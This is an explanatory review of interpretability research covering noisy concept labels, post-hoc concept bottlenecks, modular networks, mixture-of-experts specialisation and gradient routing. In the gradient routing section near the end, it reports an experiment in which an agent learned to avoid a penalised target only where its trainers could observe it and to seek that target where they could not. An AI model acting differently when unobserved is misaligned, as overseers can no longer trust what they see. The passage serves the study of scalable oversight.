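With 112 concepts, 96.5% accuracy means about four mistakes per bird and 85.4% means about sixteen. About 23% of the concepts, which Park and colleagues call susceptible, lost more accuracy than average. At 40% noise, the model was right about these only 39.6% of the time, worse than a coin toss, and right about the others 98.6% of the time. So nearly all the mistakes on a bird involved the 26 or so susceptible concepts. For 189 of the 200 species, these included the five concepts with the most weight in the final stage.

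Park and colleagues suspect that the susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, and add that noise may drown out rare ones. Rarity could explain a lot. If 5% of the birds have an attribute and 40% of its labels are flipped, 41% of the photographs are labelled "yes", and about 13 in 14 of those labels are wrong. A detector trained on such labels may end up predicting "no" almost every time, which would make it right about the attributes a species lacks but wrong about those it has. Park and colleagues don't check whether this happened. A model that always predicted "no" would have scored about 77%, so if it did happen, 85.4% is much less impressive than it sounds.

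Correcting the concepts afterwards did not fully undo the damage from noisy training labels. When given the true value of every concept, a model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy, while models trained with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% noise reached 98.4%, 95.7%, 89.4% and 53.1%. Full correction removes the encoder's mistakes, so the remaining errors come from the final stage, which had also learned from flipped labels. For one sparrow species, the 40% model gave almost no weight to "grey back", which had been among the most useful clues, so correcting that concept changes very little.

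Noise of 30% lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on the second dataset, compared with 51 on birds. This is probably because the second dataset has about 750 images per class, against about 60 in the bird data, and only a quarter as many classes, so random errors have more chance to average out. Park and colleagues did not vary these factors separately, however. At 40% noise, accuracy on the second dataset fell sharply too, from 86.5% to 41.9%.

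Real annotation errors may differ from these random flips. Koh and colleagues cleaned the bird labels by taking a majority vote within each species. With about 30 training photographs per species, that vote would reverse nearly all the flips at 20% noise. It would leave the errors that most photographs of a species share.

### Two repairs for random noise

Park and colleagues tried one fix during training and another afterwards. The first, sharpness-aware minimisation, moves the weights a short distance at each training step in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours solutions that still work when the weights shift slightly, and a network that has memorised individual wrong labels is less likely to be one of them. On birds, it raised accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%.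 It also raised accuracy from 74.3% to 79.0% with no added noise, so part of the benefit may have little to do with wrong labels.

The other repair is to correct the concepts the model is least certain about. At 20% noise, correcting ten randomly chosen concepts raised accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%, while correcting the ten most uncertain ones raised it to 82.0%. Adding sharpness-aware training raised it to 85.1%, higher than the uncorrected model with clean labels. But at 40% noise, the two repairs together reached only 12.4% accuracy.

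The simulated user in these tests always gave the right answer. A tired annotator may make mistakes on the same concepts as the model, and so may the language model used in the robot experiments.

### When the answers survive and the concepts do not

Independent training makes label noise easy to notice, because the final stage has nothing but the concepts to work with. Joint training doesn't. These are the results on birds:

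| Training | Concepts right, 20% noise | Species right, 20% noise | Concepts right, 40% noise | Species right, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 91.6% | 50.3% | 85.4% | 4.0% |
| Sequential | 91.6% | 59.3% | 85.4% | 6.1% |
| Joint | 78.4% | 69.2% | 57.3% | 50.1% |

The joint model was the most accurate on the task but had the worst concepts, probably because noisy concept labels did less to counteract its task loss. On the animal data, the damage to the concepts was hard to see from task accuracy, which fell only from 88.8% to 81.7% at 40% noise. At that noise level, the concepts were right 57.4% of the time, not much better than guessing.

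This matters for judging a third repair, which its inventors tested mainly on joint models. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method for training language models on pairs of answers, one of which people prefer. Its loss assumes only that an annotator's label is better than the model's own guess, not that it is correct. In each training step, the model draws a yes or no for every concept from its current predictions, and makes the usual update towards the label only where the draw differs from it. If the model gives the annotator's label probability *p*, the usual update has size 1 − *p*. The draw differs from the label with probability 1 − *p*, so the new update has an average size of (1 − *p*)².

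They prove that noise distorts these updates less than the usual ones. But the proof relies only on the updates being smaller, so halving the ordinary loss would satisfy it too. The updates also shrink least when the model strongly disagrees with a label, which may well be when the label is wrong. At *p* = 0.1, the size falls only from 0.9 to 0.81. The formula does imply more cautious predictions. If annotators write "yes" on 90% of the photographs that look a certain way, the ordinary loss leads to a prediction of 0.9 and the new one to 0.75. This may help users find the doubtful concepts, although a prediction of 0.75 no longer means a 75% chance of a "yes" label.

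The measured gains are a better argument for the method. With no added noise, it raised a standard joint model's accuracy on birds from 75.3% to 80.0%. Penaloza and colleagues then flipped labels according to how confident the annotators said they were, from 10% of the surest labels to 40% of the least sure, and the method raised accuracy from 73.3% to 79.3%. In a harder test, they altered labels within groups of related concepts, such as wing colours, 40% of the time. Accuracy was 68.2% with the ordinary loss and 78.0% with the new one, which is close to the new loss's result with no added noise.

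In that last test, however, the average AUC of the concept predictions was 0.695 with the new loss and 0.652 with the ordinary one, down from 0.952 with clean labels. The new loss improved the answers far more than the concept predictions.

Errors that are the same for a whole species are also hard to notice. Park and colleagues had ChatGPT fill in the bird attributes for each species and trained a model on the result. They report that its labels agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time. The measure must be stricter than plain agreement on yes-or-no questions, since coin tosses would reach 50% on those. Yet the model's accuracy was 68.5%, 5.8 points below the model with human labels, whereas randomly flipping 20% of the labels had lowered accuracy by 24 points. A network can learn ChatGPT's labels, like the usual bird labels, from any mark that identifies the species.

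### Concepts learned from other images

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model starts from an ordinary trained network, which the developers leave unchanged. They add a layer that converts the network's activations into concept scores, and a simple final stage that predicts the answer from those scores. The concept labels for the added layer can come from a separate collection of annotated images, such as Broden, which many researchers use for this purpose. They can also come from a vision-language model that labels the task's own images, as CLIP did for the robots.

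*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) calls the added layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on the task's own images. This differs from asking whether an explanation matches the model's computation. A layer can be unfaithful in the paper's sense even if the final stage uses its scores exactly as it appears to.

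They tested this on computer-generated pictures of objects that vary in shape, colour and texture. The task was to sort pictures of single objects into 36 classes. For each source of labels they compared two final stages, one that learned from the concept scores in the usual way and one that applied the true rule for turning concepts into classes:

| What taught the concepts | Concepts right on task images | Accuracy, learned final stage | Accuracy, true rule |
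|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pictures in which every object has the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Pictures in which at least one object has it | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
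| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

(DINOv3 is another image model, and Grounding DINO is a detector that searches a picture for whatever a phrase names.)

The third column does not reveal a problem. The abstract patterns, for example, had correct labels, and "striped" meant the same thing in both datasets. The layer got 98% of the concepts right on the patterns themselves. But a striped pattern that fills the frame produces different activations from a striped square on a white background, so the layer had learned a direction that only partly corresponds to stripes on the square. The final stage still learned to use the resulting scores.

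This failure can occur without leakage, so removing leakage doesn't make borrowed concepts correct. A final stage that applies the true rule has not learned to exploit extra information in the scores, but it was still wrong 79% of the time with the abstract patterns. Correct concepts don't prevent leakage either. The layer that learned from the task's own images had perfect concepts, but Schmalwasser and colleagues found that its learned final stage still used leaked information.

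Developers can get some warning of a mismatch without labelling any concepts in their own images. They train a simple classifier to tell the borrowed images from the task images by their activations, and convert its error rate *ε* into a score of 2(1 − 2*ε*). The score is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. A theorem from earlier work on transferring models between datasets bounds the concept error on the task images by the error on the borrowed images plus half this score, plus terms for sample size and for how well a single detector could work on both datasets. When the classifier is always right, half the score is 1, so the bound is at least 100% and therefore uninformative.

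The score looks more useful for ranking possible sources. On the generated pictures, it correlated above 0.9 with the accuracy concepts lost when moved from one dataset to another. For transfers between Broden and the bird photographs, the correlation was above 0.85, but this seems to be based on only four combinations of source and target.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The last four rows of the table concern wrong labels on the right images. Flipping a quarter of the true labels at random did almost no harm, but the vision-language models' mistakes did a lot. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the errors are correlated with the network's activations. If they are uncorrelated, wrong labels leave the best solution for a standard linear layer unchanged, given enough data. A labeller that reports a boat whenever it detects water makes correlated errors, so the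 layer can learn to detect water and label it "boat".

Even random flips produce errors that are correlated with the concept, because they turn a true "yes" into a "no" and a true "no" into a "yes". But at 25% noise, three-quarters of the images with a concept are still labelled "yes", compared with a quarter of the others, so a cut-off at one half separates the two groups correctly. The same reasoning applies to the bird experiments, but random noise is harmless only when there is enough data to average it out. In those experiments, where random flips were very destructive, the network had few photographs of each species and could adjust all its weights, which makes it easier to memorise individual mistakes.

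Grounding DINO's results resemble those of the worst bird model, with 85% of the concepts right but only 4% of the answers, where guessing would give about 3%. It mostly failed to detect concepts that were present. These misses barely lower concept accuracy, because most concepts are absent from any one picture. A model that tends to mark concepts as absent should be scored separately on the concepts that are present.

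These tools were trained on natural photographs, so coloured shapes on white backgrounds are an unfair test. But the errors of all three tools also correlated with the network's activations on the bird photographs.

### Random directions and random words

If a learned final stage can work with wrong concepts, it may not need concepts at all. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept layer with meaningless random directions, froze them, and trained only the final stage. On CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of directions and approached that of the original network. Bottlenecks built on real concept lists did only slightly better than those built on the same number of random directions.

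To see why, consider a network with two activations, *a* and *b*, and two meaningless "concepts", *u* = 2*a* + *b* and *v* = *a* − *b*. Then *a* = (*u* + *v*)/3 and *b* = (*u* − 2*v*)/3, so the final stage can recover both activations and answer as the original network would. Large networks have many more activations, but these often vary in only a limited number of independent ways. If the activations lie in a flat subspace, and there are at least as many random directions as the subspace has dimensions, the recovery is exact.

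Adding descriptions to class names can improve a model's accuracy even when the descriptions are meaningless. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a waffle", and earlier researchers had improved its accuracy by adding descriptions written by the language model GPT-3, such as "which has a round shape". *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced these descriptions with random words ("foot loud") or random strings of characters. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 57.34% with plain class names, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with the random text. The paper's explanation is that averaging over many variations of a phrase gives a steadier estimate of what the class name means, whatever words are added.

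This does not show that CLIP ignores the descriptions. When Roth and colleagues swapped whole lists of descriptions between classes, accuracy fell to 55.03%, lower than with class names alone. The real descriptions also changed more of CLIP's predictions than the random text did. Telling CLIP the broad category of the pictures, such as food or land use seen from above, helped more than either, raising average accuracy to 58.96% without any descriptions.

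Every phrase in the main comparison contained the class name, which alone could account for most of the accuracy. In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) removed the name and compared randomly assigned descriptions, a language model's own descriptions, and descriptions chosen by a new selection method. The method uses sample images to find descriptions that fit one class better than the classes most easily confused with it. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy was 0.08%, 11.65% and 50.10% respectively. On birds it was 0.43%, 3.47% and 41.53%. Meaning therefore matters once the name is gone, but what a language model writes about a class is a weak guide to what CLIP can recognise.

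The last figure in each set makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the method chooses among only three classes, which CLIP shortlists using the class names. The near-zero scores for random descriptions suggest that they were tested without such a shortlist. In a fairer comparison, with class names in every phrase, five selected descriptions per class scored 55.89% on birds, against 52.38% for random text. On ImageNet they did worse than random text, at 61.59% against 63.31%.

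A high accuracy score is therefore poor evidence that a concept set is meaningful, unless the developers also report the accuracy of an equally large random set under the same conditions. Even a clear lead over the random set shows only that the concepts carry useful information. Concepts can be informative even when their names are wrong, as with Grounding DINO's labels or a consistently mislabelled species. To test the names, a person has to check each concept against a sample of the task's own images, including enough images in which that concept is present.

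## Experiments on networks divided into modules and experts

If designers name a module "find", someone has to check what it finds, just as they would check a named concept. Early work on modular networks mostly did this informally, with a few examples. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) did it systematically and found that a network could follow the right plan and give mostly right answers while its modules failed to do the jobs they were named for.

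### Programs made of named steps

A neural module network, like the one that Andreas and colleagues built, runs a plan of named modules for each question or sentence. The plan, or program, can chain several steps. "All the dogs are black" becomes:

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

Suppose a network of modules must judge whether the sentence "all the dogs are black" is true of a picture. An object detector first draws boxes around things in the picture, and the find and filter modules then give every box a probability. Find should mark every dog, filter should keep the black ones, and the sentence is true if the two counts match. Training normally supplies only the final answer.

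Subramanian and colleagues used NLVR2, a collection of sentences about pairs of photographs. For 536 examples, people drew the boxes that each step should produce. The module score (F1) combines the share of a module's boxes that were correct with the share of the correct boxes that it found. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the detector misses some objects. The models received correct programs, so parsing mistakes could not cause a low score.

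| Version | Sentences judged correctly | Module score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count that also discounts overlapping and unlikely boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with the sentence's other words blanked out | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with find and filter trained in advance | 69.6% | 0.36 |
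| Both of these changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate modular network had the modules that did their assigned tasks worst. In one picture, its `find` module gave the boxes meaningless probabilities, but its `count` module still returned the correct number, three. This flexible `count` module received the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities, so it could do the finding and filtering itself. A `count` module that only adds up probabilities can't do this, which forces the earlier modules to do more of their own work. But adding probabilities can give the wrong count. If twenty boxes each have a 5% chance of containing a dog, the total is one dog, even when the picture has none.

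Word representations can also let one module do another's job. Modern networks represent each word in the context of its neighbours, so the representation of "car" in "red car" may already include "red". The find module can then return only red cars, leaving nothing for the filter module to remove. Blanking out the other words prevents this. Training find and filter in advance on another dataset, where people had labelled the boxes, also helped.

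Together, the changes lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and left the average module score at about half its maximum. Scores also varied widely between objects. For dogs, which are common in the data, find[dogs] scored 0.71, while the score for safety pins was 0.05. A user could place some trust in the module's name for familiar objects but very little for rare ones.

The team ran similar tests on DROP, a set of questions about written passages. They added a module called extract-answer, which reads the answer directly from the passage when the other modules can't express the question. This raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5, but it also raised the module error from 6.9 to 9.5 (lower is better).

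Leaving out the sorting and comparison modules also raised the error, from 6.5 to 8.4. To find the longest touchdown, a full program finds all the touchdowns and then picks the maximum. Without a module for picking maxima, the program shrinks to find[touchdown], and the find module has to select the longest one itself. An incomplete set of modules therefore has much the same effect as an incomplete concept set, because a part named for something else takes over the missing job.

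Supervising some of the modules' outputs reduced the error from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers. It also helped the network handle new operations. Models trained on "maximum" and "greater than" scored 32.3 on questions about "minimum" and "less than" without this supervision, and 78.3 with it. The image experiments showed no such benefit. On unfamiliar kinds of program, the network with the least faithful modules tended to do best.

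### Whether ordinary networks form modules

Designers impose modules partly because they assume that ordinary networks don't form useful ones. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested this by freezing a trained network's weights and learning an on-off switch for each one, with a penalty for leaving switches on. When the switches are trained on one subtask, only the weights it needs stay on. In a well-organised network, different subtasks should use different weights, and the same subtask should use the same weights wherever it comes up.

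Networks that had learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers partly separated the two operations, which shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle. But networks did not reuse parts. In one task, a network received four numbers and had to output *a + b* and *c + d*, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. A single adder would have been enough, but both a simple feedforward network and a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, learned addition twice, in separate places. When the researchers removed every weight needed for the first sum, the feedforward network got 20% of the first sums right and 94% of the second. The recurrent network got 2% and 100%.

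If a network computes two sums with separate weights, someone who found and repaired one "adder" would fix one sum and leave the other broken. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the network has to bring different inputs to the same place in the same format, and the weights that carry the data also transform it.

The same thing happened with simple commands such as "jump twice", which a network had to translate into JUMP JUMP. After the network had learned every kind of command, the researchers trained the switches on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself. This switched off almost half of the output layer's weights for JUMP, and performance on combinations fell sharply. The network seems to have stored weights for particular combinations instead of one general rule for "twice".

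These findings are mostly about how efficiently a network learns and how well it generalises. They also matter for the network's readability, because someone looking for one part per function may find several parts that share a function, or a part that covers only some cases.

### Learned routing against correct routing

If training does not produce reusable parts, designers can supply separate modules and let the network learn when to use each. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this with about 20,000 models on invented tasks that had between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest task, the input was two numbers and a label for the current rule, and each rule computed *αx₁ + βx₂* with its own weights *α* and *β*. There were as many modules as rules, so each rule could have its own module.

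One experiment compared an undivided network with three modular ones. In the first, the router received the whole input. In the second, it received only the rule label, and in the third, the researchers supplied the correct routing. The network with correct routing performed best in most comparisons, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. Networks with learned routing usually outperformed the undivided network, but often only slightly. Even the router that received only the rule label did not learn to assign one module to each rule, although it only had to copy the label.

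Some models collapsed, meaning that one module went unused while another handled several rules. One collapse score is 1 − *Rp*, where *R* is the number of modules and *p* is the share of the work done by the least used one. It is 0 when all modules do equal work and 1 when a module does none.

Modules can be used equally often without specialising. With two rules and two modules, a router that chooses between the modules at random with equal probability shows no collapse, but its choice is unrelated to the rule. Mittal and colleagues therefore also measured the mutual information between modules and rules. Both collapse and specialisation got worse as the number of rules grew.

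Collapse is a natural result of training a router and its modules together. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which both start out acting at random. A module that happens to improve early can then be sent more examples and improve further. In one image classification design, all but two of the training methods tried led to complete collapse.

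Mittal and colleagues knew the right division because they had invented the rules. Their results support building in a correct structure, but they did not test a wrong one.

### What language-model experts specialise in

Large language models use learned routing on a much bigger scale. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router chooses afresh in each of many layers and for each token, which is a word or part of a word. It selects the few subnetworks, or experts, with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router:

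*output = Σ pₑ Eₑ(x)*,

where *Eₑ(x)* is the output of expert *e* and *pₑ* is its weight, which is zero for every expert the router did not select. Command A+, a model from the company Cohere, has 218 billion weights but uses only 25 billion for each token, because the router picks 8 of 128 experts.

The main purpose of dividing a network into experts is efficiency, since the model can store more without doing more computation per token. Gao and colleagues also count the design as a form of built-in interpretability, because the router's path through the experts can be traced. But that path is only a list of expert numbers. The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) points out that when a network learns its own routing, nobody knows in advance what each module will specialise in.

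The subject of a text is a poor guide to which experts process it. *RouterInterp* (2026) tracked about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal texts and code. For most experts, no source made up much more of the tokens they received than it did of the whole sample. The paper explains this by proposing that each expert covers a scattered set of very narrow topics. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that handles common words such as "the" and "in", and question words such as "what", whatever the subject.

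Other researchers find more recognisable jobs at a finer scale. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that early experts join pieces of words, middle ones handle syntax, later ones retrieve domain knowledge, and the last ones enforce formatting. One expert in the model OLMoE specialises in patent and legal citations.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They ranked individual neurons inside the experts of six models by how much each contributed to its layer's output, taking the router's weights into account. For each kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples of different kinds and about 6% expected by chance.

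These specialised neurons sit in experts that serve several subjects. For a typical subject, between 13% and 23% of experts held more than their share of the neurons used only by that subject, and the router chose these experts more often for that subject. An expert can therefore be used more for medicine without being devoted to it. Even on the same subject, multiple-choice questions and free-form text shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, so dividing a model by subject alone would miss the difference between formats.

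Zhou and colleagues also used their ranking to shrink the models. Models that kept the top-ranked 75% of their neurons retained 91–98% of their average performance, and keeping half the neurons reduced memory use by 36–43%. The ranking shows which neurons a developer can delete to make a model more efficient, but it doesn't show that the remaining neurons are interpretable, because a model can need a neuron that has no meaning anyone can state.

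### Removing experts

Knowing where the router sends a token does not show which experts the answer depends on. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) compared four routing and activation statistics, such as how often the router uses an expert, with the effect of removing that expert. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026), which describes a separate removal experiment on Command A+, reports that none of the four statistics in that comparison predicted an expert's importance.

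Before removing anything, Salomone and colleagues named six families of 16 experts, three for languages and three for skills, according to how strongly the router preferred them for each kind of text. They then blocked one family at a time. To count as a module, a family had to do more damage to its own kind of text than 16 random experts did, and no more than a third as much damage to any other kind. They compared languages with languages and skills with skills. Damage here is the rise in the model's loss when predicting text, in nats, a unit like bits:

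| Family removed | Damage to its own text | Worst damage elsewhere | Module on raw figures? | Module after allowing for sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.43 (English) | Yes | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Just | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.37 (English) | No | No |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.08 (general) | Yes | No |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Just fails | No |
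| General reasoning | 0.10 | – | No | No |

Only Arabic was clearly a separate module. Removing its family made the model about six times as uncertain about the next token of Arabic text. Spanish looked like a separate module on one collection of texts, but on another, removing it also made the model worse at Arabic. The mathematics family looked separate when the model was tested on predicting written solutions. But when the model had to solve problems itself, removing that family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points in mathematics and 11 in general reasoning, although those tests had only 25 and 80 questions.

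Salomone and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why Arabic separates easily. They suggest that its distinct script and vocabulary help, but Chinese has both too and failed the test. Zhou and colleagues' finding may explain why most families failed. If neurons for mathematics and code sit in the same experts, removing whole experts can't remove one set without also removing the other.

In an earlier experiment with more selective effects, *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) removed only the experts that ranked in the top 128 for one subject and no other. Removing the mathematics experts lowered the score on a mathematics competition from 77.1% to 67.3% and the score on science questions by 1.7 points. Removing the science experts lowered the science score from 70.9% to 59.1%, while the mathematics score rose slightly. These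 effects are selective enough to meet Salomone and colleagues' one-third limit. The selection rule helps explain this, because it spares every expert that is also heavily used for another subject. It therefore finds only the separable part of a skill, and most of the model's mathematical ability is evidently elsewhere in the network.

Experts can also duplicate one another's work. In Command A+, blocking as many as 32 of the most widely shared experts lowered accuracy on general questions by only about 11 points, which is evidence against the idea that a small group of experts does essential work for every subject. But *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) found that in another model, removing a single expert cut average accuracy by 16%, while removing all the others in the same layer made little difference. On arithmetic, removing the 70 least useful experts, about 27% of the total, lowered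 accuracy by 14%, and removing the 40 most useful ones reduced it to zero.

If removing an expert does no harm, the expert may be idle, or another expert may be able to take over its work. The difference matters for finding out what the expert does or making sure that an ability is gone, but not for saving memory.

### Experts with assigned subjects

People can assign each expert a subject before training instead of letting the router choose freely. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) built a language model with eight experts, one for each source of text, such as court opinions, medical papers, news and Reddit. During training, each document went only to the expert for its source, which is coarser than masking updates to individual weights.

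They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing, so lower is better. Unseen sources included tweets, computer code and old books. The ordinary model in this comparison trained on equal amounts of text from each source, as the divided one did:

| Model | Small, known sources | Small, unseen sources | Large, known sources | Large, unseen sources |
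|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9 | 25.3 | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| One expert | 18.4 | 28.8 | 13.8 | 21.1 |
| Weighted mix of experts | 17.8 | 21.4 | 13.4 | 17.0 |

"One expert" means the assigned expert for text from known sources, and whichever of the eight did best for text from unseen sources. The assigned subjects did not fit the unseen sources, and even the best single expert did worse on them than an undivided network.

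Mixing the experts softens the division by treating the text's source as unknown and using Bayes' rule to weight each expert by how well it has predicted the text so far. This repaired the damage, but running several experts takes more computation, and in the large model the advantage over an ordinary network nearly disappeared. The known sources also overlapped. For Reddit text, the Reddit expert received about 80% of the weight, the general web expert 11% and the news expert 8%. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that a fixed notion of domain is "too rigid".

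Switching off the expert for a source raised the small model's average perplexity on that source from 18.2 to 28.5, compared with 30.6 for a model that had never trained on it. The assigned expert therefore seems to hold most of what the model learned from a source, a much cleaner separation than for most of the families in Command A+. But all eight experts share the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and training on any source updates those layers. Gururangan and colleagues warn that, as a result, removing an expert does not guarantee that the model has forgotten that expert's source.

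*FlexOlmo* (2025) assigns experts to datasets so that organisations can train on private data separately and combine the results later. With four datasets, its average score was 47.8, against 51.5 for an unrestricted mixture-of-experts model that used twice the computation. The aim is control over data, and the scores don't measure whether anyone can interpret the experts.

People can also set the boundaries without naming the subjects. *EMO* (2026) routes all the tokens in a document to experts from the same pool, on the assumption that a document usually stays on one subject. It argues that labels for predefined subjects are ambiguous and hard to obtain, and that they reflect human biases. The groups of experts that form have no names, but they should be usable on their own.

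AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, assigned experts to jobs instead of sources. Each layer had four experts, modelled on networks in the human brain, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Another language model assigned each sentence in 3,055 worked examples to one of the four. The experts were trained on these examples first, then the router, and finally the whole model was trained on 939,000 ordinary examples without assignments. The division between experts largely survived, even though the labelled examples made up only about 0.3% of the data.

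Some experts' names matched what they did. The router's use of the social expert correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much a sentence concerned mental states. Removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. Accuracy matched or exceeded that of similar models without assigned jobs. Other divisions between experts were less clear. Some reasoning tasks drew on several experts, and a test for units that respond to language identified the language expert in early layers but the world-knowledge expert in later ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues have not shown that the method works on models with more than 3 billion weights.

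In this design each expert has its own attention weights, which removes one of the shared parts that worried Gururangan and colleagues. But a token can still pass through the social expert in one layer and the logic expert in the next, so the logic expert may depend on something the social expert computed. Preventing this would require separate streams inside the model.

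## Experiments that choose which training data update which weights

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for controlling which parts of a network can learn from each example. The whole network stays switched on, whereas Gururangan and colleagues switched each expert off for every source of text except its own. Designers need labels only for data related to the ability they want to isolate, and they don't have to specify how the chosen part should work.

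### From a label to a masked update

Gradient routing changes only the stage of training that works backwards from the loss to compute the gradients:

1. The network processes the example as usual, with every part active.
2. The example's label selects a mask. This gives each chosen part a number, usually 1 if the part may learn from the example and 0 if it may not.
3. On the way back, training multiplies the gradient passing through each part by that part's number.
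4. The usual procedure updates the weights using the altered gradients.

In code, Cloud and colleagues replace a layer's output *h* with *m* × *h* + (1 − *m*) × stop(*h*), where *m* is the mask and stop(*h*) has the same value as *h* but lets no gradient through. The sum equals *h*, so the network's answer doesn't change, but the gradient passing back through *h* is multiplied by *m*.

For example, suppose a network predicts *a* + *b*, where *a* is the only weight in its ordinary block and *b* is the only weight in a removable block. Both start at 0, the right answer for virology texts is 1, and the loss is ½(*a* + *b* − 1)². The gradient is *a* + *b* − 1 for both weights, and each training step lowers the loss by subtracting half of a weight's gradient from that weight.

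| Training text | Prediction | Change in *a* | Change in *b* | *a* and *b* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, labelled | 0 | 0 (masked) | +0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Virology, unlabelled | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 |

Without the mask, the first text would have raised both weights to 0.5. After training on both texts, the network gives the right answer, and deleting the removable block lowers its prediction to 0.25.

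### The original experiments

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code, here 32 numbers, and then rebuilds the image from it. The images were handwritten digits. They routed the digits 0–4 to the top half of the code and 5–9 to the bottom half, and penalised large code values to make the halves specialise. They then trained a separate decoder on the bottom half alone. It could rebuild 5–9, but for 0–4 it produced nearly the same image every time. The result held across 20 runs. Separating the digits this way is hard because an autoencoder that has seen only 0–4 can also rebuild 5–9 quite well.

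The next test used a language model with 303 million weights, whose 20 layers pass information through a shared list of numbers. Whenever the next word was "California", only the first number could pass gradients back in layers 6–18. After training, increasing that number made the model write about California. The words most closely aligned with the number also included Oregon, Colorado and Texas, although training had not restricted gradients for those words.

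In one gradient routing experiment, researchers trained a small model on children's stories and tried to make it bad at those that mention forests, trees or woodland, a fifth of the total. They added extra neurons, routed the training updates from selected words in the forest stories to those neurons, deleted the neurons, and briefly retrained the model on the other stories. The main comparison was with data filtering, which means training a new model without the stories labelled as forest stories. With complete labels, the ability was hardest to restore by retraining after filtering. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. But the model also got worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed data.

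A virology test on a model with 700 million weights gave less clear-cut results. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to a block of neurons. Deleting the block raised the loss by 1.69 nats on virology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at first it did more harm to what they wanted to keep. After retraining on both, the remaining increases were 0.18 on virology papers and 0.03 on web text. This gap was almost as large when they left the 20 routed words out of the measurement, so the block had held more than those words. The comparison somewhat favours the method because the virology retraining used only two documents.

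The last experiment tested the behaviour of an agent on a five-by-five grid. The agent was supposed to walk to a diamond and avoid a ghost, but the trainers could see which one it had reached only in some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares they could check. Ordinary training rewarded the agent for reaching either one, unless the trainers saw it reach the ghost. The agent learned to avoid the ghost where the trainers could check and to walk to a nearby ghost where they could not. With gradient routing, the agent had one expert for each destination, and observed episodes updated only the matching expert. After training, the diamond expert alone did reasonably well with 1% of squares under observation. At 5%, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much observation.

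### Why missing labels do less harm

In several of these experiments, the chosen block came to handle related data that nobody had labelled, as well as the data routed to it. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Their explanation is that the features the block learns from the labelled data also help the network predict the related data. This reduces the errors on the related data, so training does less to build the same features in the rest of the network.

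The two-weight example shows part of this. After training on the labelled text, *b* already supplied half of the answer, so only half was left to learn from the unlabelled text, and *a* learned only half of that. If a share *p* of the virology texts have labels and training takes many small steps, *a* ends at (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*). That is 0.09 with a tenth of the labels missing and 0.33 with half missing. If filtering discarded the labelled texts and the ordinary block trained on the others, *a* would reach 1 in both cases with enough repetition.

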